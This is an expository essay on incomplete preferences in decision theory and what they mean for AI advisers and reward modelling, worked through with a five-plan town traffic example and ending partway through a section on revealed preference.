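# Which value comparisons an AI must resolve to act well

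## What it means to leave a comparison unresolved

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. Standard models assume that the agent ranks everything that might happen from worst to best, with ties allowed, and that choosing well means taking the action that leads to the highest-ranked outcome. Designers of AI systems have mostly kept this assumption because a single number to maximise is easy to compute with. But people often cannot say which of two outcomes is better, and an AI acting for them may have no better grounds for an answer. The question is whether such an AI must still rank every outcome, or only enough of them to choose among the actions available to it. Economists have built theories that do without a full ranking since the early 1960s, and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what it means for two outcomes to be unranked.

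### Five plans for a town

Suppose an AI system advises a town council on five traffic plans. Engineers have scored each plan on how much travel time it saves and how quiet it leaves residential streets, with higher scores being better. The system adds the two scores, weighting time by w (between 0 and 1) and quiet by 1 − w.

| Plan | Time saved | Quiet | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 2 + 7w |
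| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 9 | 9 − 7w |
| E | 8 | 1 | 1 + 7w |

Nobody has told the system what w is. Two of the ten comparisons among the five plans don't depend on w, because B scores higher than C on both counts and A scores higher than E on both. The other eight are open, because the order of the plans in each pair changes at some value of w between 0 and 1. For instance, A overtakes B once w passes 4/7, where 2 + 7w reaches 6.

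A *preference relation* specifies which options an agent considers at least as good as which others. If A is at least as good as E, and E is not at least as good as A, the agent prefers A. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is *indifferent*. If neither is at least as good as the other, the comparison is *unresolved*, which many writers call a preferential gap. A relation is *complete* if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is *transitive* if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. While w remains unknown, the system counts one plan as at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high at every weight. This relation is transitive but far from complete.

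The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguishes *best* options from *maximal* ones. A best option, which Sen (2016) calls "optimal" in *Reason and Justice*, is at least as good as every other available option. An option is maximal if the agent prefers no other available option to it. Every best option is maximal, and the two ideas coincide when a transitive ranking covers every pair. When some pairs are unranked, a maximal option may not be best. In the town, C and E are not maximal because B and A beat them. A, B and D are all maximal, but none of them is best. If the council fixed w at 4/7, A and B would tie at 6 and the other three at 5, so A and B would both be best.

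### Telling a gap from a tie

An agent with no preference between A and B may consider them equally good or may have a gap, meaning it hasn't ranked them against each other. A single choice between them looks the same in both cases. The usual way to tell the cases apart is the *small-improvement test*, in which the agent compares B with A+, a slightly improved version of A. If the agent considers A and B equally good, then by transitivity it must prefer A+ to B. If it still has no preference, it did not consider A and B equally good.

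If both of plan A's scores rise by 0.1, to (9.1, 2.1), the new plan beats A at every weight but still trails B whenever w is below about 0.56. The comparison with B therefore remains unresolved, and the test shows a gap. If w were fixed at 4/7, the extra 0.1 would put the new plan ahead of B.

Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) traces the argument to Ronald de Sousa, with later versions by Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Her own example compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher. If neither career seems better, an extra $1,000 for the lawyer does not seem to make the legal career the better of the two, though it plainly makes it a little better than it was. Raz's example used a lawyer and a clarinetist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.

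Whether an improvement settles the comparison depends on its size. If the council has narrowed w to between 0.56 and 0.58, plan A scores between 5.92 and 6.06 against B's 6, so the comparison is still open, but adding 0.1 to A's score puts it above B at every remaining weight. An improvement therefore reveals a gap only if it is smaller than the gap. A large enough improvement closes even a wide gap. For example, raising A's quiet score from 2 to 7 makes A win at any w.

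Gaps also differ from ties in that they are not transitive. The comparison between E and B is open, and so is the one between B and A, yet A is better than E at every weight. A system that recorded both open comparisons as ties would have to conclude, wrongly, that E is as good as A.

### Where gaps come from

Some gaps come from missing information. The council might know exactly what it wants and still have no reliable forecast of how much time plan A would save. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) describes a policymaker in this position, with clear goals but no agreed probabilities, who can defend some comparisons to any reasonable critic but has no solid basis for many others.

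Reflection also takes time, and an agent may have all the relevant facts without having worked out what they imply. Sen points out that theorists often assume people know whatever follows from what they know, as though anyone could see the answer to a mathematical puzzle on hearing it. A system with a deadline may likewise have to act before it has worked out the answer.

Disagreement among the people served produces gaps even when each person has a complete ranking. Say the town's drivers put w at 0.9 and the residents of its main street put it at 0.2. Drivers rank the plans A, E, B, C, D, and residents rank them D, B, C, A, E. If the system records only the preferences both groups share, it gets B over C and A over E, with the same eight gaps as before. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe taking the overlap of two rankings as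 common in methods for decisions with several criteria.

A comparison can also stay unresolved because one person's values conflict. Sen imagines a man, Ashraf, who can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anybody, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may think as hard as anyone could and still conclude that neither rescue is at least as good as the other. Many other comparisons remain easy for him; he would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria, for example. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) makes a similar point about Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. On this view, perfect forecasts of both futures would not have made the choice easy. The paper also discusses liver allocation, where sending organs further gives sicker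 patients a fairer chance but adds transport time and the risk of damage to the organ. Simulation can help rule out policies that do worse in every respect, but it can't determine how many deaths regional fairness is worth.

Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. One view is that there is always an answer and people just don't know it. Chang objects with an example in which you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. Neither tastes better to you, and a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. It is hard to see what fact about your own taste you could be missing. This argument seems persuasive for drinks but less so for careers or town plans, where nobody has the authority over the answer that you have over your own taste. Chang gives further arguments for those cases.

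Raz held that options like these are incomparable. Chang thinks they can still be compared, by a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal, which she calls being *on a par*. Suppose Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and a small improvement to either would not change that. Now suppose Michelangelo is made slightly worse in a single respect, again and again, until he is a very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative than that sculptor, so the two are comparable. If one small step in one respect can never turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too, though none of the three familiar relations holds between them. The weak point is the premise about small steps, which resembles the reasoning that one hair never makes the difference between bald and not bald. Chang acknowledges the resemblance but argues that it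 is misleading.

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, John Broome takes the resemblance at face value. On his view, "better" is vague, as "red" is, and the student's two options are a borderline case. A comparison is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable way of making "better" precise. (Each of the town's weights w could be one such way, and B would then be definitely better than C because it wins on all of them.) Broome once supported this account with a "collapsing principle": if x is definitely not better than y, but it is not definite that y is not better than x, then y is definitely better than x. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who wants a holiday in a large country and otherwise does not care about size. France is borderline large and Ireland is definitely not large, so the principle implies that France is definitely the better destination, which could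 be true only if France were definitely large. Part of Broome's remaining argument is that the case for going to Britain seems to strengthen by degrees as the journey gets safer, which vagueness explains more easily than a uniform zone of incomparability does. He considers this formal evidence inconclusive.

An AI adviser can leave this dispute unsettled, but it needs to know whether learning more could close the gap it faces. Sen calls a gap *tentative* if more information or thought might close it, and *assertive* if it is itself the conclusion of the reasoning. If w is unknown because nobody has asked the council, asking may be worthwhile. If the councillors have thought it through and hold that there is no rate at which quiet trades against time, asking will still produce a number, but one that misrepresents their view. Chang goes further in *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the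 Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, saying that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par already distorts values. She proposes that the machine recognise the hard choice and hand it to people, who resolve it by committing themselves to one option. Someone has to close such a gap by deciding, and it matters a good deal whether the council or its software does so.

A tentative gap does not excuse an agent from acting now. In the old story, Buridan's ass starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better. Sen remarks that one of them probably was better, but that the ass should still have eaten either.

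### Whether rationality demands a full ranking

The classic attack on completeness is Aumann (1962), *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. Aumann granted that all the axioms of utility theory describe real people inaccurately, but he doubted completeness even as an ideal and called it "perhaps the most questionable" of them. He argued that some comparisons concern situations the agent will never face, and that others are too complex for an honest judgment. People can also have rough preferences with no exact boundary. For example, someone may prefer cocoa to a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, prefer the gamble when the odds are reversed, and refuse to name the odds at which they would switch. Aumann did not see why forcing an answer would be rational, and he showed that much of utility theory holds without the completeness axiom.

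The council could easily be in the cocoa drinker's position. It might be sure that a point of quiet is worth more than a quarter of a point of time and less than four points of time, but decline to be more exact. In that case, w lies between 0.2 and 0.8. All eight open comparisons change order inside that range, so all eight stay open, and the councillors don't seem to have made any mistake.

The standard reply is that choice reveals preference. Even if the council says it cannot compare A with B, it will build something, and if it builds A, then for practical purposes it ranked A at least as high as B. Gilboa and colleagues observe that completeness is "almost a truism" for economists who define preference by choice, and they also take seriously the worry behind this reply. A theory that records only well-founded preferences leaves open what the agent will do in all other cases, where it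 may act foolishly.

But choices made across gaps may not form a ranking. If the council can choose only between E and B, it may pick E, because B is not better. Between B and A, it may pick B for the same reason. Between A and E, it must pick A. Read as preferences, these choices put E at least as high as B, B at least as high as A, and A above E. This revealed relation is complete because it covers every pair, but no ranking fits it because it is circular.

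The preferences people reveal also depend on how they are asked. Cailloux and Destercke recount an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues on two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly, 48 per cent took the full clean-up. Another 170 people named the figure that would make two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up in only 12 per cent of cases. If each method reveals a ranking, the two rankings differ. Some behaviour could even indicate a gap in a person's ranking. Cailloux and Destercke also report a proposal by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer to count a pair as incomparable when a person will pay a small price to put off the decision.

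Gilboa and colleagues answer the reply by giving the agent two relations. One contains only the preferences the agent could persuade others to accept, and is usually incomplete. The other is complete and guides action, and it only has to contain preferences that nobody could convince the agent were wrong. They compare the first to a criminal court, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the second to a civil court, which has to find for one side. The reply seems able to establish little more than that an agent needs some way of acting in every situation it meets. The agent can have one without holding that the option it took was at least as good as the one it didn't take.

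### What a single reward number does

Much of machine learning imposes the full ranking anyway. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models, raters compare pairs of outputs and developers fit a reward model, a function that gives each output one number. Since any two numbers can be compared, the function ranks every pair of outputs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) concludes that reward and utility functions can at best approximate human preferences, since experiments have found people who do not rank some pairs of options. Using one reward model also assumes that a single reward can represent raters who differ, an assumption that *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) criticises.

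The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical method, sets the probability that a rater favours x over y at 1/(1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))), where r is the reward. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), only "clear" preferences fit this form. An even split among raters means equal rewards, and no value of r represents an unresolved comparison.

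Suppose raters split evenly between A and B and between B and E, but all choose A over E. The even splits alone would give the three plans equal rewards, so the model would also predict an even split between A and E. If each pair comes up equally often, the best fit is a compromise that ranks A above B and B above E. It predicts that 68 per cent of raters will choose A over B, 68 per cent B over E, and only 82 per cent A over E. The fitted rewards therefore include two preferences that the direct comparisons did not support, and understate the one that all the raters shared.

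Self-driving cars are another example. According to Wang, their planning software typically combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one score, using weights that engineers tune until the car drives acceptably, and nobody defends those weights as an ethical judgment about who should bear which risk. Wang also doubts that the main alternative, Pareto optimisation, helps. It discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In the town example, that leaves A, B and D, whether the council had gaps between them, thought them equally good, or strongly preferred B.

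Language models are a more complicated case, as Wang acknowledges, because a chatbot can tell the user that a choice is hard. The reward used in training ranks the chatbot's replies, and a reply that leaves two town plans unranked can receive the highest reward.

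## Writing down preferences that have gaps

Decision theorists have found two ways to avoid the full ranking that a single reward number imposes. An agent can keep a single score for each option and infer less from it, or it can keep a set of scores and prefer one option to another only when every score in the set ranks it higher. The set records gaps exactly, but it also commits the agent to some surprising choices between gambles. Philosophers disagree about whether the method or the gaps are at fault.

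### One score that works in one direction

With an ordinary utility function u, the agent prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y). Aumann required only that u(x) > u(y) whenever the agent prefers x to y, so a higher score does not imply a preference. Setting w to 1/2 in the town example gives such a function. Plan B scores 6, A and D score 5.5, C scores 5 and E scores 4.5. These scores match the two settled preferences, B over C and A over E, but they also rank B above A, which the council never did. Someone who saw only the scores could tell that the council does not prefer A to B, because A would then have the higher score, but could not tell whether it prefers B to A.

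For a single choice, half a utility function is enough. Suppose an agent takes the available option x with the highest score. If it preferred some other available option y, then u(y) would be greater than u(x), and x would not have had the highest score. So the agent prefers nothing on offer to x, which makes x maximal. In the town, w = 1/2 selects B, w = 0.7 selects A and w = 0.3 selects D, all of them maximal. A designer who wants one number to maximise can therefore have it without claiming that it ranks the outcomes. (An agent that changes the weight between choices can still trade its way to a worse position, the problem known as a money pump.)

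The weight w must lie strictly between 0 and 1. At w = 1 only time counts, so plan A, at (9, 2), ties with a quieter version at (9, 3). The council would prefer the quieter version, but the agent might pick plan A.

Choosing by weighted score can also rule out a maximal option. Suppose the council rejects B as too expensive, leaving A, C and D. C is maximal because neither A nor D beats it at every weight. A scores below C when w is under 3/7, and D scores below C when w is over 4/7. But C never has the top score, because the better of A and D always scores at least 5.5. An agent that picks a weight and maximises the score will therefore never build C, although its preferences permit it to.

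### A set of scores

The agent needs more than one function to record which comparisons are open. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* that a set of functions can always record them if preferences meet the standard conditions other than completeness. Their theorem concerns *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. A sure outcome also counts as a lottery.

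The conditions are as follows. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, and the relation is transitive. *Independence* requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes how they compare. For instance, the council prefers B to C if and only if it prefers a 30 per cent chance of B, and otherwise D, to a 30 per cent chance of C, and otherwise D. *Continuity* requires that a comparison which holds all the way along a converging sequence of lotteries also holds at the limit. The possible outcomes must also form a compact space, which for the town just means that time and quiet run over a bounded scale that includes its endpoints. Given all this, there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

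p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected score, the sum of p(x)u(x) over the outcomes x. The agent prefers p if, in addition, at least one function gives p a strictly higher expected score. It is indifferent if all the functions tie. If one function puts p ahead and another puts q ahead, the comparison is unresolved.

The town example shows why preferences with gaps need a set of functions. A change to a plan is acceptable if the council would welcome it or at least not mind it. Halving or doubling an acceptable change gives another acceptable change, and so does adding two of them together. The acceptable changes therefore form a convex cone. When w is unknown, this cone is the quarter of the plane in which neither time nor quiet decreases. It has two straight edges, and each corresponds to one function, time alone or quiet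 alone. If the preferences were complete, the cone would widen to a half-plane, which has a single edge and so needs only one function.

The set U is not strictly unique, because the preferences stay the same if we rescale a function, add a constant to it, or include averages of functions already in the set. Scoring plans on time alone and on quiet alone gives the same preferences as using all the weights from 0 to 1, since every other weighted score is an average of those two. So if the council has narrowed w to between 0.2 and 0.8, the system only needs to compare plans at 0.2 and 0.8.

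It also explains a defect that Evren (2014) points out in *Scalarization methods and expected multi-utility representations*. The set in the theorem typically includes functions that give two options the same value even though one is strictly preferred, as time alone does with (9, 2) and (9, 3). Evren identifies the preference relations for which a compact set of functions without this defect exists. For those relations, we can find what an agent may choose from a convex set of lotteries (one that contains every mixture of its members) by maximising one function at a time. Plan C shows why the mixtures matter. If the council may toss a coin between A and D, the toss has an expected score of 5.5 at every weight and beats C, so C is no longer maximal.

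### A set of probabilities

A gap may instead lie in the agent's forecasts. The economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper that first circulated in 1986, made the distinction precise by dropping completeness. Bewley's first theorem takes payoffs already measured in utility and a finite list of possible states of the world. It keeps the other usual conditions, Independence among them, and derives a closed convex set Π of probability distributions such that the agent prefers x to y exactly when

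E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π.

All the distributions agree about events with an objectively known probability, such as a fair coin toss. If Π contains a single distribution, the theory reduces to the ordinary one. A second theorem also derives the utility function, assuming that the agent can rank all lotteries that don't depend on the uncertain state.

Consider a bet that pays 10 if some event occurs and loses 8 if it does not, where the agent can say only that the event's probability p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The expected value is 10p − 8(1 − p), or 18p − 8, which runs from −0.8 to 2.8, so the agent prefers neither the bet nor staying out to the other. The other side of the bet is worth 8 − 18p, which runs from 0.8 down to −2.8, so that comparison is unresolved too. An agent with one exact probability would prefer one side or the other to staying out unless p were exactly 4/9. This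 agent would prefer the first side only if the prize rose above 12, because only then is the expected value positive even at p = 0.4.

Bewley thought this described ordinary life better. If two people with the same aims and evidence choose differently, the standard theory usually implies that their probabilities differ, so they should be willing to bet against each other. But people often disagree about joint decisions and rarely bet on them. In Bewley's model, they bet only if the lowest probability one of them gives an event is higher than the highest probability the other gives it. Two people whose ranges are 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.7 would not bet against each other.

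This differs from caution. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler modelled caution with a complete ranking that values each option at its lowest expected value over the set. Such an agent ranks staying out first, at 0, then the first side at −0.8 and the other side at −2.8. If it already held the first side, it would pay up to 0.8 to get rid of it. Bewley's agent would have no preference for paying anything. Its preferences alone don't determine what it does instead, so Bewley adds a rule of inertia, under which the agent leaves its current position only for something it prefers.

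Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call the two sources of gaps "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes". Bewley's model, with one utility function and many probability distributions, captures the first. A model with one probability distribution and many utility functions captures the second. An agent may be undecided in both ways.

Gaps in preferences and uncertainty about facts can look alike. Suppose the council settles on w = 4/7, at which A and B tie at 6, but then learns that A will save 10 points of time if a bypass opens and only 8 if it does not. If the council knows only that the probability of the bypass is between 0.4 and 0.6, A's expected score lies between 5.89 and 6.11, so its comparison with B is unresolved again. Asking the councillors more about time and quiet would not help, but a traffic forecast might.

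A pair of gambles separates the cases. One gives B if the bypass opens and C if it does not, and the other does the reverse. Everybody prefers B to C, so an agent undecided only in its tastes will prefer whichever gamble gives B in the more likely event. An agent whose probability for the bypass runs from 0.4 to 0.6 can't rank them.

### A coin toss between unranked plans

Each function in a set assigns a gamble the average value of its outcomes. Some philosophers think this is a mistake when the outcomes are unranked. Their best-known test is *opaque sweetening*, a puzzle Caspar Hare published in 2010. Let A+ and D+ be plans A and D with both of each plan's scores raised by 0.1, and let a fair coin decide what the town builds.

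| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | A | D |
| Sweetened gamble | D+ | A+ |

At every weight, the plain gamble has an expected score of 5.5 and the sweetened one has 5.6, so an agent with a set of weights prefers the sweetened gamble. But if the coin lands heads, the sweetened gamble gives D+ and the plain one gives A, and if it lands tails, they give A+ and D. Both comparisons are open. The agent knows in advance that it will not prefer the sweetened gamble's outcome once it sees the coin, so it is unclear why it should prefer that gamble now.

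Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, answer that an agent should not always defer to what it will think with full information. For example, one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. The agent can be certain that after the toss it will not be indifferent between the two results, but it should still be indifferent between the gambles beforehand. An agent that defers to a future judgment of "not preferred" but not to one of "not indifferent" needs a justification for treating them differently, and Francis and Gustafsson find none that works.

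Treating states with unranked outcomes as neutral, so that only the states with a preference count, can lead to circular preferences. Suppose there are three equally likely states and three gambles. Across the states, in order, the first gamble yields A+, D, A, the second yields A, A+, D, and the third yields D, A, A+. The first gamble is preferred to the second because it yields A+ rather than A in the first state, and their outcomes in the other two states are unranked. By the same reasoning, the second is preferred to the third, and the third to the first.

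Francis and Gustafsson's positive argument uses a third gamble, which gives D on heads and A on tails. The sweetened gamble is better than the third gamble whichever way the coin falls. If the agent is indifferent between the third gamble and the plain one, which offers the same two plans with the same chances, then by transitivity it must prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one. The indifference is the disputed step, and they derive it from cases without gaps, using an option worse than both plans in every respect. Here that option is N, building nothing, which scores 0 on both counts, and the derivation uses four gambles over equally likely states.

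| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | D | N |
| Second | N | D | A |
| Third | D | N | A |
| Fourth | D | A | N |

Each gamble differs from the one before by swapping N with A or with D between two states. Nobody disputes that A and D are better than N, so an agent that cares only about its chances should be indifferent to each swap. By transitivity, it is indifferent between the first and fourth gambles. These agree in state 3, and the *sure-thing principle* lets an agent ignore states in which two gambles agree. The agent should therefore also be indifferent between the mirrored gambles, A then D and D then A. Someone who rejects this conclusion but keeps transitivity and the sure-thing principle has to say that something besides chances matters even in the swaps with N, which seems hard to accept. *Hard Choices Made Harder* (Doody, 2021) extends the puzzle to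 a set of plausible constraints that no decision theory for such agents can jointly satisfy.

### Gambles that beat what their outcomes do not

Plan C is a harder case. An even chance of A or D beats C at every weight, 5.5 to 5, yet the council prefers neither A nor D to C. This violates *Negative Dominance*, a principle Lederman (2023) formulates in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. It requires that an agent who prefers one lottery to another also prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The agent only ever receives one of a gamble's outcomes, so it is hard to see where the gamble's advantage could come from. For agents with complete preferences the principle is almost trivial, because it amounts to the claim that one lottery is at least as good as another if its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best.

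Negative Dominance does not settle Hare's puzzle. The principle permits a preference for the sweetened gamble, because that gamble may yield A+, which the council prefers to the A that the plain gamble may yield. An agent could accept the sweetened gamble without preferring the A–D toss to C.

Lederman's main result is that such an agent must give up something else. The proof uses four further assumptions. The first is that one plan is at least as good as another if it scores at least as high on both counts. The second is that a plan is at least as good only when this holds, so every trade-off is left open. The third is that a lottery whose outcomes differ on a single dimension is exactly as good as its average outcome. The fourth is Independence. These four assumptions are inconsistent with Negative Dominance, and the town's scores are enough to prove it.

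1. The plans (9, 5) and (1, 5) differ only in time and average to C, at (5, 5), so an even chance of them is exactly as good as C. The same holds for (5, 9) and (5, 1), which differ only in quiet.
2. By Independence, a lottery that gives each of these four plans a one-quarter chance is also as good as C.
3. Raise (1, 5) to (1, 9) and (5, 1) to (9, 1). Each change is an improvement, so by Independence the new lottery is better than C.
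4. Two of its outcomes, (9, 5) and (9, 1), differ only in quiet and average to (9, 3). The other two, (5, 9) and (1, 9), differ only in time and average to (3, 9). By Independence again, an even chance of (9, 3) or (3, 9) is better than C.
5. But neither (9, 3) nor (3, 9) is better than C, which contradicts Negative Dominance.

Lederman shows that the argument works without the second assumption, which looks extreme because most people would give up a little quiet for a great deal of time. The argument only needs two comparisons like those in the last step to be open, and they stay open when w can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. A weaker version of the third assumption, which allows for diminishing returns and some risk aversion, also produces the conflict.

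Lederman is inclined to explore giving up Independence. He constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and averages a lottery's outcomes only when they are all comparable with one another. On this theory, an agent also prefers any lottery that offers better chances in the sense used in Hare's puzzle. But the theory gives odd results in the steps above. An even chance of (9, 5) or (1, 5) is as good as C, and so is an even chance of (5, 9) or (5, 1), but a coin toss between these two gambles is not as good as C. The usual justification for violating Independence, that people care especially about avoiding the worst result, does not seem to apply here, and Lederman says that a new one is needed. He also reports finding no simple formula for such preferences, which matters to anyone who has to program them.

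*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) gives a separate reason to doubt Independence. Hill imagines someone who has seen fifteen draws from an urn of black and white balls, nine of them black. They might gladly take a bet that wins $15 on black and loses $10 on white, but have no settled view of one that wins $1.5 million and loses $1 million. If money matters to them in proportion to its amount, the small bet is equivalent to a 1 in 100,000 chance of the large one, so Independence requires the same answer to both. Hill's remedy is to require stronger beliefs for a preference when the stakes are higher. This seems sensible for gaps in beliefs, but it doesn't help with the A–D toss, where the probabilities are known and the stakes are the same throughout.

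One can also keep both Independence and Negative Dominance by enlarging the set of functions, if one gives up the assumption about averages on a single dimension. Lederman's proof uses every function that never falls when time or quiet rises. One of these gives a plan 1 point if both its scores are at least 5, and 0 otherwise. It gives C 1 and the A–D toss 0, so the agent no longer prefers the toss. But the larger set leaves much else unresolved. A 99 per cent chance of a plan at (9, 9) and a 1 per cent chance of one at (4, 4) gets only 0.99 from this function, so the agent would not prefer even that gamble to C.

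### The dominance argument against gaps

Negative Dominance can also be used to argue against gaps themselves. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) combines it with a principle called Personal Good. Under this principle, one lottery is better than another if it gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good prospects. "Better prospects" means better chances of better lives, so each person's prospects are compared in the same way as the plain and sweetened gambles.

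Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are unranked, and that a coin decides the lives of two people, Ann and Bea.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Ann artist, Bea banker | Ann banker, Bea artist |
| Second lottery | Ann better-paid artist, Bea artist | Ann banker, Bea banker |

The argument then runs as follows.

1. If two outcomes differ only in whether one person is an artist or a banker, the outcomes are unranked as well. So one artist and one banker, either way round, is unranked against two artists and against two bankers.
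2. A small enough pay rise for Ann in the outcome with two artists leaves it unranked against both mixed outcomes.
3. No outcome of the second lottery is therefore better than any outcome of the first. By Negative Dominance, the second lottery is not better.
4. Ann has an even chance of art or banking in both lotteries, but in the second the artist's life is better paid. Bea has the same even chance in both. By Personal Good, the second lottery is better.

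The last two steps contradict each other, so anyone who accepts the principles must deny that the two lives were unranked. They can't reject the second step by saying that the result is an improvement because Ann gains and Bea only moves between unranked lives. That treats an unranked change as neutral, and with three people in place of three states it produces the same circle of preferences as before.

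Tarsney and colleagues get the same result when they replace Ann and Bea with groups, and the two careers with ways of distributing lives within a group. The result then covers trade-offs such as total welfare against equality. If one of the "lives" is never existing, the argument also counts against the view that adding a person can make the outcome neither better nor worse than before, nor equally good. Tarsney and colleagues present the argument as a case for completeness but accept that a reader may reject a premise instead.

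### What a defender of gaps can give up

Dropping Independence does not help here, because the argument does not use it. Lederman's consistent theory assumes there are no gaps within a single dimension, so its consistency is no longer guaranteed once one person's possible lives can be unranked.

Some egalitarians already reject Personal Good. Suppose one coin toss gives two people either 1 unit of welfare each or nothing each, while another always gives slightly more than 1 to one of them and nothing to the other. Personal Good favours the second toss because each person's prospects are slightly better, but egalitarians object that the second toss guarantees inequality. That objection has nothing to do with gaps. Anyone who gives up Personal Good must also be ready to say that a policy may be no improvement even if it gives everyone affected better prospects, which an adviser to a town council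 would find awkward to explain.

The remaining principle is Negative Dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson reject with an example. One job offers $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. The alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both money and holiday in proportion to their amount could well prefer the fixed package to the gamble, because it is better than the gamble's average in both respects, even if they don't prefer it to either package in the gamble. Francis and Gustafsson criticise Negative Dominance as an "overall-ranking fetish" because it depends only on whether one outcome is preferred overall and ignores the considerations for and against it. On this account, the A–D toss has an advantage over C because on average it saves more time and leaves the streets quieter.

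Tarsney and colleagues suggest replacing it with a weaker principle. An admissible completion is any way of filling in the gaps that respects the settled preferences and the basic constraints on ranking. Under the weaker principle, one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible completion, some outcome of the first beats some outcome of the second, though not necessarily the same outcome each time. The A–D toss meets this condition when the completions are the town's weights, because A beats C whenever w is over 3/7 and D beats C whenever w is under 4/7, so at least one of them beats C at every weight. The second lottery for Ann and Bea also meets it. If an artist's life is at least as good as a banker's, the outcome with two artists is better than either mixed outcome, and if it is worse, the outcome with two bankers is. Tarsney and colleagues conjecture that the weaker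 principle is compatible with their other premises whenever the lotteries and populations are finite.

This reply suits Broome's view of gaps as vagueness better than it suits Chang's view that options can be on a par. If two careers are on a par, it is unclear why rankings that leave out that relation should have any authority over the choice.

The two main premises also conflict in a case without gaps, which further weakens the argument. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery over ever larger populations in which each person, if they exist, has a two-thirds chance of a life worth +1 and a one-third chance of one worth −1. The last people added always have the bad lives and outnumber all the others by one, so the total is certain to be −1. Reversing every sign gives a lottery that is worse for each person but certain to total +1. Personal Good favours the first lottery, but if the total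 is what matters, Negative Dominance forbids preferring it. At least one of the principles therefore has exceptions, although it might still hold for the finite choices a town faces.

For a system that stores a set of weights, the simplest option seems to be to give up Negative Dominance. Every weight the council might have ranks the toss above C, so a rule that forbade this preference would overrule all of them. But part of the original worry remains. Suppose the town already has a plan at (5.4, 5.4), and the system exchanges it for the toss, which the system prefers. If the coin selects A, the preferences themselves don't stop the system from then swapping A for C, because the comparison between A and C is open. The same is true if the coin selects D. Either way, the town could end up with (5, 5), which is worse than the plan it had.

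## Collecting judgments without forcing an answer

Before a system can store a set of weights for the council, someone has to find out which comparisons the council has settled. A single choice cannot show this, because the same choice can result from a preference, a tie or a gap. Economists have shown that choices across several menus can distinguish these cases, and have run experiments to measure how often people have gaps. Developers of AI systems mostly collect answers in a form that does not record gaps.

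### What several menus reveal

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, reject the common belief that the preferences people reveal by choosing must be complete. Their theory starts with all the options a person would be willing to choose from each menu, or set of available options. The usual test of consistency is the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Suppose a person is willing to choose x from a menu that also contains y. If they are willing to choose y from some other menu containing x, the axiom requires that they also be willing to choose y from the first menu.

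Eliaz and Ok replace this with the *weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority*. Under this axiom, a person is willing to choose y from a menu only if, for each option x they would choose from that menu, they would choose y from some menu containing x. Lombardi (2007) connects the axiom with a pattern of choice in which no available option beats a chosen one, and every rejected option loses to at least one chosen option.

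Suppose the council would make these choices among A, D and E.

| Menu | Acceptable choices |
|---|---|
| A, E | A |
| A, D | A or D |
| D, E | D or E |
| A, D, E | A or D |

The council breaks the standard axiom. D is acceptable on the full menu and E is acceptable beside D, so the axiom requires E to be acceptable on the full menu too. The weaker axiom allows the council to reject E, because E is never acceptable when A is available.

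The table also shows a gap between A and D. If the council considered them equally good, either both would rule out E or neither would, but only A does. E is plan A with a point taken off each score, so this is the small-improvement test carried out through choices.

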